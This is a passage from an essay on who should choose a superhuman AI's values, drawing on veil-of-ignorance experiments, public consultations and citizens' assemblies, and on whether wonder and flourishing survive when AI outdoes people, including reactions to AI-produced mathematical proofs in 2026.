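MacAskill would like an AI to have values so broad that few people could object to them. It might help people think through a moral dilemma, but it wouldn't tell them that Kant was right. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that people may be comfortable with an AI that nudges them towards virtue only because they like its makers' values. Broad values partly address this worry, but somebody still has to decide which values are uncontroversial.

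### Choosing rules from behind a veil

One way to correct for a narrow group choosing an AI's values is to keep its members from knowing what they stand to gain, an idea that comes from Rawls's original position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) tested this in five studies with 2,508 people. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

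In one version, participants played a game in which four players cut down trees for wood. Some had fields full of trees, and others had only a few. Each participant chose a rule for an AI assistant, which could either raise the group's total by working mostly in the dense fields or help the players who were worst off. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose. Participants' choices affected how much they earned.

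Those who didn't know their position were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst off and to mention fairness when explaining their choice. When they later learned their position and could choose again, they were more likely to keep the same rule, even if changing it would have paid them more. Neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately explained the difference.

This is encouraging because it suggests that a fair procedure can change what people choose without changing who they are. But participants chose between only two rules. The one they tended to reject resembles option A in the earlier example, where the total is largest and the rich get most of it. Neither rule resembled option B, which gives up a little at the bottom for large gains in the middle, so the result doesn't show that people would choose as Rawls expected. The stakes were also small, and the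 researchers imposed the veil. Nobody could impose one on the holders of superhuman AI, so the experiment is mainly an argument for agreeing on rules early.

### Asking the public

Companies and governments have also asked ordinary people what AI should do. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, on a constitution written by the public. The nonprofit has since run international surveys called Global Dialogues. OpenAI consulted people in 2025 about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Taiwan's government held an online assembly in 2024 about false information, including advertisements that use AI to imitate celebrities.

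| Exercise | Who took part | What changed | Who had the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result, and later added a principle on disability to its own constitution | Anthropic |
| Model Spec consultation, 2025 | More than 1,000 people from about twenty countries | OpenAI adopted some suggestions and turned down others | OpenAI |
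| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 people per round, from dozens of countries | Developers can use the findings, but none has to | Any company that uses them |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 447 people, after the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers | A new law made large platforms check who their advertisers are | The legislature |

The 2023 exercise is the best documented. Participants wrote 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic's staff removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, then turned the remaining statements that had broad support into principles. About half of the ideas in these principles matched Anthropic's existing constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. A model trained on it was as capable as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed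 less social bias on a standard test.

A thousand ordinary Americans wrote rules that worked at least as well as the company's own, partly because the procedure left out whatever divided them. It excluded, for example, the statements that AI should give priority to the needs of marginalised communities and that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because neither won support across the different groups of voters. The exercise therefore left unanswered the sort of questions on which it would matter most whose values guided a superhuman AI.

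OpenAI's participants compared possible answers to sensitive questions and explained which they preferred. Their judgements mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes. Some participants would have let its models produce political messages tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the danger of mass persuasion. That was probably wise, but it shows how little power the participants had. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an earlier report on the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that AI researchers generally want the public involved once there is a technology to react to, and not when people are choosing what to build. The companies' consultations fit that preference.

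Taiwan's assembly had more effect because an elected body could turn its conclusions into law. Voters could remove the lawmakers, whereas the companies' participants had no power to remove anyone.

### Whether a representative group would choose well

Even if the people controlling the AI were a perfect sample of humanity, they could still make bad decisions. In 1968, a Gallup poll found that 20% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people and 73% disapproved. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had unanimously struck down the laws against such marriages. All nine judges were white men with law degrees, yet they decided this question far better than a representative sample of Americans would have.

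But judges can't be trusted with everything. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, an equally unrepresentative court ruled that black Americans could not be citizens. Both courts consisted of educated white men, so nobody could have predicted from the judges' backgrounds which court would do right. The 1967 court did right partly because it had to apply a constitution that promised equal protection, and because the couple's lawyers could argue their case. The holders of a superhuman AI might have neither constraint.

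Representative groups can also be wrong about facts. Stanford HAI reports that in a series of AI forecasts, the public's expectations about capabilities matched the experts' only 9% of the time. When the two differed, the public usually expected slower progress. If the experts are right, a representative assembly would prepare too late unless someone persuaded it that progress would be faster. The experts' optimism about benefits may not be as well founded, since people who correctly predict what a machine will do can still be wrong about who will profit from it.

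A representative group's main advantage is that its mistakes are less likely to favour a particular set of people. If the people in control come from one city and one industry, they will tend to share the same blind spots, and others will suffer the consequences. A mixed group will also have blind spots, but someone in it is more likely to notice when a plan would ruin dry farmland or insult a religion.

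### When random selection and deliberation help

Choosing people by lot has a further advantage when the position is powerful, because it keeps out those who want power most. But it works only if a fairly large number of people are chosen. If 30% of humanity held some harsh view and nine people were chosen at random, there would be about a 10% chance that most of them held it. With 101 people, the chance would be negligible. Organisers also have to persuade the people chosen to take part. Most of those who received the Taiwanese government's text message never did, and those who did were probably more interested in politics than those who didn't.

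Deliberation, in which people hear evidence and argue with one another before they decide, helps most when an issue is new to them and they have not yet taken sides. Ireland used it on abortion, which politicians had avoided for years and on which many people had already taken sides. In 2017, after months of hearings, 64% of a citizens' assembly of about a hundred people supported abortion without restriction as to reason. Changing the constitution still required a referendum, in which 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban.

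After months of study, an assembly's members are no longer typical of the public, because they know things that everyone else doesn't. That may make their decision better, but it weakens their claim to speak for people who never heard the evidence. The Irish procedure avoids this problem by holding a referendum, which lets everyone else judge whether the members were persuaded for good reasons.

Whoever prepares the evidence for a deliberation has a lot of influence over its outcome. An AI company could choose a thousand people fairly by lot and have its own AI write their briefing papers and answer their questions. They might all leave convinced of what the company believed at the start. Deliberation about superhuman AI would therefore need advisers the company did not choose, and preferably critics with access to the same systems.

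### People who are not in the room

A random sample can miss small minorities altogether. In an assembly of 60, a group that makes up 1% of the population has a 55% chance of having no members. In a sample of 1,000 it would have about ten members, but the other 990 people could ignore them. Organisers can reserve places for small groups, though they then have to decide which groups deserve them. Taking part online also requires an internet connection and knowledge of a language the organisers use, which would exclude many of the people who would gain most from a fair share of AI's benefits.

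Even a carefully drawn sample leaves out children, animals and people not yet born. Some Japanese towns have tried to represent future people by asking residents to speak for them. In Yahaba in 2015, some groups discussed the town's plans as themselves, while others imagined that they were living there in 2060. Those who spoke for the future were more willing to support difficult long-term projects. This method is cheap and useful, but the people of 2060 did not choose their representatives and cannot complain about them. The residents also had to guess what their successors would want. A holder who spoke for the unborn would also be guessing, but would have the power to make sure that the people who were eventually born agreed with him.

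## Can wonder and flourishing be provided by others?

A ruler with superhuman AI could cure a child's leukaemia while she slept, but he couldn't make friends or learn the piano for her. So even a ruler who shared everything and judged people's needs correctly might be unable to give them good lives. Wonder is harder to classify, because other people can arrange a good deal of it, for example by taking a child to see the sea for the first time.

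### What wonder is

Aristotle thought people began to philosophise out of wonder, first at small puzzles and later at the moon, the stars and the origin of the universe. Someone who wonders notices her ignorance and wants to escape it, and her wonder ends once she understands. In his example, a beginner is amazed that no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, but a geometer who knows the proof would be amazed if one did. He also said that people took up this kind of inquiry only once they had the necessities of life. Mathematics began in Egypt, he said, because the priests had leisure, which presumably depended on other people growing their food.

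In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), Descartes called wonder the first of the passions. He described it as a sudden surprise that makes us attend to something unusual before we know whether it is good or bad for us. He thought it useful because it helps people learn and remember, but he warned against excess, as in people who seek out oddities only to marvel at them. His remedy was to learn about as many things as possible.

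Both philosophers thought that explanation ends wonder, so in their view an AI that answered every question would only complete that process. Ronald Hepburn disagreed in his essay "Wonder" (1980). He argued that some wonder survives explanation, and that there may be no explanation that could end our wonder that the world exists at all. People who feel this kind of wonder are not trying to use its object, and Hepburn thought it was related to moral attitudes such as respect, humility and gentleness.

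Nussbaum takes a similar view in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001). Most emotions concern how things affect our own goals, as when we fear losing a job. A person who feels wonder is fully aware of a thing's value but hardly aware of how it affects their own plans. Nussbaum distinguishes wonder, which makes people want to leap or run, from awe, which makes them want to kneel.

Helen De Cruz distinguishes awe from wonder differently in *Wonderstruck* (2024). She thinks both emotions arise when something doesn't fit our beliefs and we feel a need to revise them. Awe is a response to vastness, while wonder is a response to a glimpse of something just beyond our understanding, even something as small as a beetle. She also argues that people cultivate both emotions through practices built up over centuries, including religion, stage magic and science. Nobody invents these practices alone, so in that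 sense everyone's wonder already depends on other people.

Whether a ruler could supply wonder depends on why it matters. If it is only a means to knowledge, an AI that delivered the knowledge directly would make it unnecessary. If the feeling is good in itself, he could supply it by putting a drug in the water that made everybody marvel at a blank screen. Most people would think something had gone wrong, and Nussbaum's account explains what. If wonder is a way of valuing something for its own sake, it can be misplaced, and it requires a person to pay attention to the thing. The ruler could build a waterfall ten miles high, but the attention would have to come from people themselves. He might also prefer awe to wonder, because awe makes people feel like kneeling, and that makes them easier to govern.

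### What other people can supply

| Part of a good life | What others could supply | What is left for the person to do |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Cures and prevention | Very little |
| Safety | Protection from violence, accidents and hunger | Very little |
| Free time | An income and machines that do the chores | Decide how to spend it |
| Discovery | Teachers, instruments and hints | Work something out |
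| Achievement | Training and equipment | Succeed through skill and effort |
| Friendship | Chances to meet people | Care about someone who cares back |
| Self-direction | Options, information and freedom from interference | Choose, and live with the choice |

Help does not always spoil an achievement. A climber who uses a rope has still climbed the mountain, unless her guide carried her up it. A good teacher knows how large a hint to give, and an AI might learn to judge this better than any human teacher. A ruler can let people direct their own lives mostly by leaving them alone, but if he could withdraw that permission at any time, he would still dominate them.

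Hedonists would object to the table's last column, because on their account doing something matters only if it feels good. The best-known reply is a thought experiment in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Neuropsychologists offer to float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you come out briefly to choose your next experiences, but while inside you don't know you are in a tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out and look after them.

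Nozick expected people to refuse the experience machine for three reasons. They want to do things, not just feel as though they were doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, but it makes no sense to ask whether a body in a tank is brave or kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

Some of those refusals may come from a dislike of change. In a small study published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. He found that 46% chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, and 87% when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail. Clearly people won't accept a life, however bad, just because it is real. But more than half of those told nothing chose to give up a familiar life for an unknown one, which is hard to explain if they cared only about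 their experiences.

Nozick also described a result machine, which gets less attention than his experience machine but resembles superhuman AI more closely. It makes whatever difference to the real world you would have made, so if you would have cured malaria, it cures malaria. You haven't been deceived, but you haven't done anything either. Nozick was most disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us. A mother whose child has malaria should still use the machine at once, and nobody should have to stay ill so that a researcher can feel useful. The machine takes something away from people only when doing the thing themselves was part of the point.

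### Games, fun and a solved world

Even if a result machine did everything useful, people could still play games, which the philosopher Bernard Suits thought would be the one thing left worth doing. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules against it because without them there would be no golf.

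Suits imagines a Utopia in which machines supply every good on request and computers already hold all knowledge. Two citizens grow restless. John Striver wants to build a house, though he could have one immediately, and William Seeker wants to solve a scientific problem, though he could look up the answer. Both have chosen obstacles they don't need, so both are playing games. The Grasshopper, who speaks for Suits, infers that games are the ideal of existence, since they are what people would do if they didn't have to do anything. He then has doubts, because most people want to believe they are doing something useful. In a dream, he sees them vanish as soon as he convinces them that their work is a game.

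The game of Go offers some evidence. Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that there was now an entity nobody could defeat. But Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and found that their decisions became better and more original after superhuman programs arrived. People can evidently enjoy an activity that machines do better. But Seeker's research, unlike Go, used to be more than a game.

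Yudkowsky took up the same problem in Fun Theory, a series of essays from 2008 and 2009. He noticed that most descriptions of paradise sound dull after the first day, and asked whether people with unlimited time would run out of fun. He discusses a character in a Greg Egan novel who edits his own mind until he loves carving table legs, and has made more than 160,000 of them. The man is perfectly content, but Yudkowsky thinks he has wasted his life because he learns nothing new from making more of them. In his view, a good life requires novelty that people learn from, challenges that get harder, and minds that grow to meet them.

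Yudkowsky also wants people to live by their own strength. If a superhuman AI stepped in whenever someone struggled, people's efforts would no longer determine how their lives went. He would rather have it improve the background conditions of life, as if the laws of nature had become more favorable, and leave the rest to people. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, humans live in comfort alongside machines that outclass them at everything important, and Yudkowsky complains that this reduces the humans to minor characters. He proposes building an AI that is not a person, so that it can't take the leading role. That might protect people's pride, but it would not protect discovery, because such an AI could still find the answers first.

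Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes two ways people might become redundant. In shallow redundancy, nobody needs their labour, but they still have reasons to exercise, shop, study and bring up children. In deep redundancy, even these activities lose their practical purpose, because a pill keeps people fit, an AI chooses better presents than they would, a machine writes knowledge directly into their brains, and robots do much of the work of parenting better than parents do.

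Bostrom thinks life could still be very good, and offers five defences against emptiness:

- Pleasure would still be available, and in far greater amounts than now.
- Experiences can have texture as well as pleasantness, such as a deep appreciation of music or nature.
- People can do things for the sake of doing them.
- They can give themselves artificial purposes, by setting a goal that they can reach only through their own effort.
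- Other people and traditions can call for them in particular. If a father wants his daughter at his birthday dinner, a wittier guest will not do.

Anyone could use machines to supply the first of these, and perhaps the second. The last shows that other people can give someone a purpose just by wanting her to take part. A ruler can't order people to want this, but he could easily destroy that desire, for example by giving everyone artificial companions that never cancel plans.

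### Mathematics after October 2026

Mathematicians are now in something like Seeker's position. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Nearly every result came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.

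The manuscripts varied in reliability. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that at first only 127 of the solved problems came with a version that software could check. The number soon rose to about 300. Researchers told The Verge they had found nonsensical explanations and results already published by others, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*.

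Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check each logical step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

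Many mathematicians responded to the October release with grief. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, cried so hard that he woke his daughter. Jagran Josh's *‘Annihilated My Research Area’* reports that the papers included 16 questions he had been working on. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes a collection of more than a hundred testimonies. Matt Zaremsky, who had spent four years on one conjecture, said it was as if he had been slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton when a rich company blew up the site and handed him the bones. Terence Tao, perhaps the most famous living mathematician, compared the release to a spoiler, which nobody can unhear.

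Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, was grieving for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her problem, rather than for its answer. She wanted to do the thinking herself, which is Nozick's first reason for refusing the experience machine, though her loss was real and nobody had offered her a choice. An amateur mathematician called van Doorn anticipated this loss in 2025, when he told Quanta Magazine that if he wanted to finish his projects, and wanted them to be his, he had to do it then.

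Others felt wonder. Alpöge, who had said after graduating that he dreamed of proving the Riemann hypothesis, admitted that he had lost a "principal guiding light". But he called what he saw "one dawn across science of something far greater", in a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He had chosen the approach, and then Claude "began to leave me in awe". He works for the company that makes Claude, which is a reason for some caution. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

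Optimism was common before the autumn. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* (Understanding AI) draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in July, many of whom expected AI to help them with their work rather than replace them. Even those who thought it might surpass them at everything said people would still have reasons to do mathematics. In a June interview that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao imagined large collaborations in which humans kept the creative parts and AI did most of the technical work. Alpöge's account makes that division of labour look doubtful, since Claude supplied some of the most creative steps.

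### Whether understanding is left

If AI finds the proofs, understanding them might still be left to people. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems have only ever been a by-product. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, also holds that understanding is the goal of research. According to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, he compares ideas to children, who must grow over the years, and avoids using AI when he thinks about his own ideas. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and gain insight from, so the 17 million lines don't count as one.

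Redefining the word "proof" doesn't restore what Chu lost. But these writers are right that knowing something is true is different from knowing why. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so the announcement mostly confirmed what they already believed. Alpöge himself is not yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Mathematicians now have an enormous unexplained object to explore, which should delight anyone with Aristotle's kind of wonder.

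Mathematicians may not be needed for long to explain an AI's proofs, because an AI that can find a proof can probably learn to explain it. People would still have to follow the explanation for themselves, just as every student has to understand Pythagoras' theorem for herself although Greek geometers proved it long ago. But the chance to understand something before anybody else does would disappear. Not everyone needs that chance, and solving a crossword is no less fun because the setter knows the answers. Mathematicians, however, train for a decade partly in the hope of adding something to what humanity knows.

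The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis to inventing a helicopter that could reach the top of Everest, which would have nothing to do with mountaineering (The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). A helicopter landed on the summit in 2005, and hundreds of people still climb the mountain every year. This supports the mathematician Nestor Guillen, who told reporters that people won't give up solving problems any more than they will stop dancing. But climbers pay their own way or find sponsors who like to watch. If universities and governments have been paying mathematicians mainly for answers that AI can now supply, many may have to continue as amateurs. A generous ruler could fix that by paying them to think, though some would then suspect that they were playing Suits's game at the ruler's expense.

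### The effect of AI and the effect of its owners

Chu's problem would still have been answered if a public university had owned OpenAI's model. Superhuman AI may answer people's questions before they can, whoever controls it, and a fair division of its benefits or a world parliament would not change that. Jordana Cepelewicz, the maths editor of Quanta Magazine, makes a complaint that applies whoever owns the models. She describes problems as journeys on which people stumble across new ideas, whereas AI models "just skip to the end" (The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026)).

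When a small group controls the AI, its members also decide which questions it answers, when the answers are released, and how much everyone else may know about how it found them. After OpenAI's first major result in September, more than two dozen Fields medallists published a letter warning that AI companies were closing off lines of inquiry without producing understanding. Over 8,000 colleagues signed it, but OpenAI still released the manuscripts a few weeks later.

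OpenAI helped to set up an independent advisory group of nine mathematicians, whom it does not pay and who may criticise it publicly. But *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) reports that they may not advise on how fast the company's mathematical research should go. The group urged AI companies to publish results promptly and to disclose the model and prompts behind them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published results but did not disclose the model or the prompts. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power", which is unfair to the results but reasonable given that OpenAI made the decisions.

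Some researchers have responded by no longer listing open conjectures at the end of their papers, in case AI companies collect them. This harms mathematicians' practice of sharing their best questions freely, on which their wonder depends. The change stems from mistrust and might not have happened if mathematicians had controlled the model.

However, spreading control more widely would not protect unanswered questions. If a thousand groups each had such a model, any one of them could publish an answer, and nobody could take it back. A single holder could withhold answers until people asked for them, but would then be hiding knowledge from everyone else and could decide who got to make which discovery.

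It might be better for mathematicians to keep a register of problems that companies agree to leave to people for, say, twenty years. The public would lose little if these came from the purest parts of mathematics, but reserving a problem whose answer might help cure a disease would be indefensible. The arrangement would also work only while few companies had capable models and those companies kept their word.

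Outside mathematics, the holders could control much more. They could decide which subjects an AI tutor teaches, who receives a drug that improves memory, and which lines of research are too dangerous for anyone else to pursue. Some limits would be sensible, since a curious teenager shouldn't be able to explore how to design new viruses. But a group with the power to forbid virology could also forbid other subjects, such as history, for bad reasons.

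### What experiments show about awe, choice and money

Psychologists have studied awe more than wonder. Virginia Sturm and colleagues (2020) asked 52 older adults to take a weekly fifteen-minute walk for eight weeks, and told about half of them to look for things that inspired awe. That group reported more awe and joy on their walks, and their daily distress fell more. Paul Piff and colleagues (2015) had 90 students spend a minute looking up at tall eucalyptus trees or a building. When an experimenter then dropped some pens, those who had looked at the trees picked up more of them.

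These effects last for weeks at most, so we can't learn much from them about what keeps a life interesting for centuries. Sturm's study does fit the idea that wonder takes effort from the person who has it, because both groups went for walks but directed their attention differently.

Some evidence on choice comes from care homes, where other people provide almost everything. In 1976 Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin gave plants to residents on two floors of a home in Connecticut. Residents on one floor were told that they were responsible for their own lives, and they looked after the plants themselves. Those on the other floor were told that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants. The first group became more active and cheerful. Eighteen months later, 7 of its 47 members had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group. A gap that large would arise by chance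 about one time in eleven, so the evidence for the famous claim that choice kept people alive is weak.

A study by Richard Schulz from the same year is more relevant to a ruler who can change his mind. Students visited people in a retirement home, and residents who controlled the timing of the visits, or at least knew it in advance, did better than those who had surprise visits or none. After the visits stopped, the residents who had benefited declined and did worse than the others. The study had only 40 residents in four groups, so the result is fragile, but it suggests that giving people control and then taking it away may be worse than never giving it.

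Ronald Fischer and Diana Boer (2011) combined data from more than 420,000 people in 63 countries and found that individual freedom predicted well-being more consistently than national wealth did. But free countries differ from unfree ones in many other ways, and everyone in the data lived in a world that still needed their work.

Cash-transfer trials test how giving people money affects their lives. Joel McGuire and colleagues (2022) combined 45 studies of about 117,000 people in low- and middle-income countries. On average, cash raised well-being by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In an American trial that ended in 2023, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others received $50 a month. Those who received the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others and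 spent most of the extra time on leisure. They were less stressed and had better mental health in the first year, but these gains soon faded.

Money therefore helps, particularly the very poor, but it doesn't seem to transform how people live. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) compared money with work among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, most of whom had nothing to do all day. Some received a weekly payment, others received about the same amount for doing a simple job, and a third group received neither. The job improved psychological well-being much more than the money alone, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

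In an older, discouraging case, people read less after they gained free time. The textile factory in Marienthal, an Austrian village, closed in 1929, and nearly everyone lost their job. Researchers found that loans from the workers' library fell by 49% over two years, although the library had stopped charging for them.

But the villagers of Marienthal were also poor and frightened, and the refugees had lost their homes. Both groups lived in societies where work earned respect, so being idle was humiliating. If nobody had to work, that shame might disappear, as it mostly has for pensioners. On the other hand, the refugees knew that someone wanted the job done, and a job that a ruler invented just to occupy people might help them much less. No trial has tested what happens to people when nobody anywhere needs their work, and none could while the world still needs it.

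### Which limits to keep

If people need some difficulty, removing every limit on their lives may be a mistake. Pope Leo's encyclical describes flourishing through old age and illness, and most families know what it means. An old man who can no longer carry his shopping learns to accept help, and the boy next door learns to offer it. But this would be a dreadful reason to withhold a cure, because even a family that grows closer while caring for a sick relative would rather the relative got well.

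The claim is more convincing for limits that make an activity possible, such as not yet knowing the answer, or having only so many evenings to spend with friends. Suits's games and Bostrom's artificial purposes also depend on limits, though people choose them. A defender of the encyclical could reply that people learn less from a limit they can remove, because dependence changes them only when they can't escape it. That may be true, but it supports accepting limits that nobody can remove, and superhuman AI might leave very few of those.

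Under narrow control, the holders could impose their view of human limits on everyone. A holder who agreed with the pope might keep life-extending treatment from people who wanted it, while a transhumanist might make it compulsory, or pay for nothing else. Letting each adult decide comes closest to respecting both views, but refusing gets harder as more people accept. For example, a student who turns down a memory drug still has to compete in exams with classmates who took it.

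On a more sweeping view, nobody could give humanity a good future from outside, however kind they were. People everywhere try to control their surroundings. They want to survive, gather resources, use them efficiently and get better at all of this, and their curiosity serves the same purpose. If control is what humanity fundamentally wants, then on reflection it would want to stay in charge of its own future, and even a comfortable, bloodless AI takeover could be bad for people.

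This view makes curiosity too practical. Astronomers study galaxies they will never control, and Chu did not want power over her problem. People also willingly hand over control to others, such as surgeons and pilots, as long as they can choose when. And if control is what matters, the view is an objection to rule by a few humans as well as rule by machines. If nine people ran the world, humanity would still be in charge, but almost everyone would have lost control of the future.
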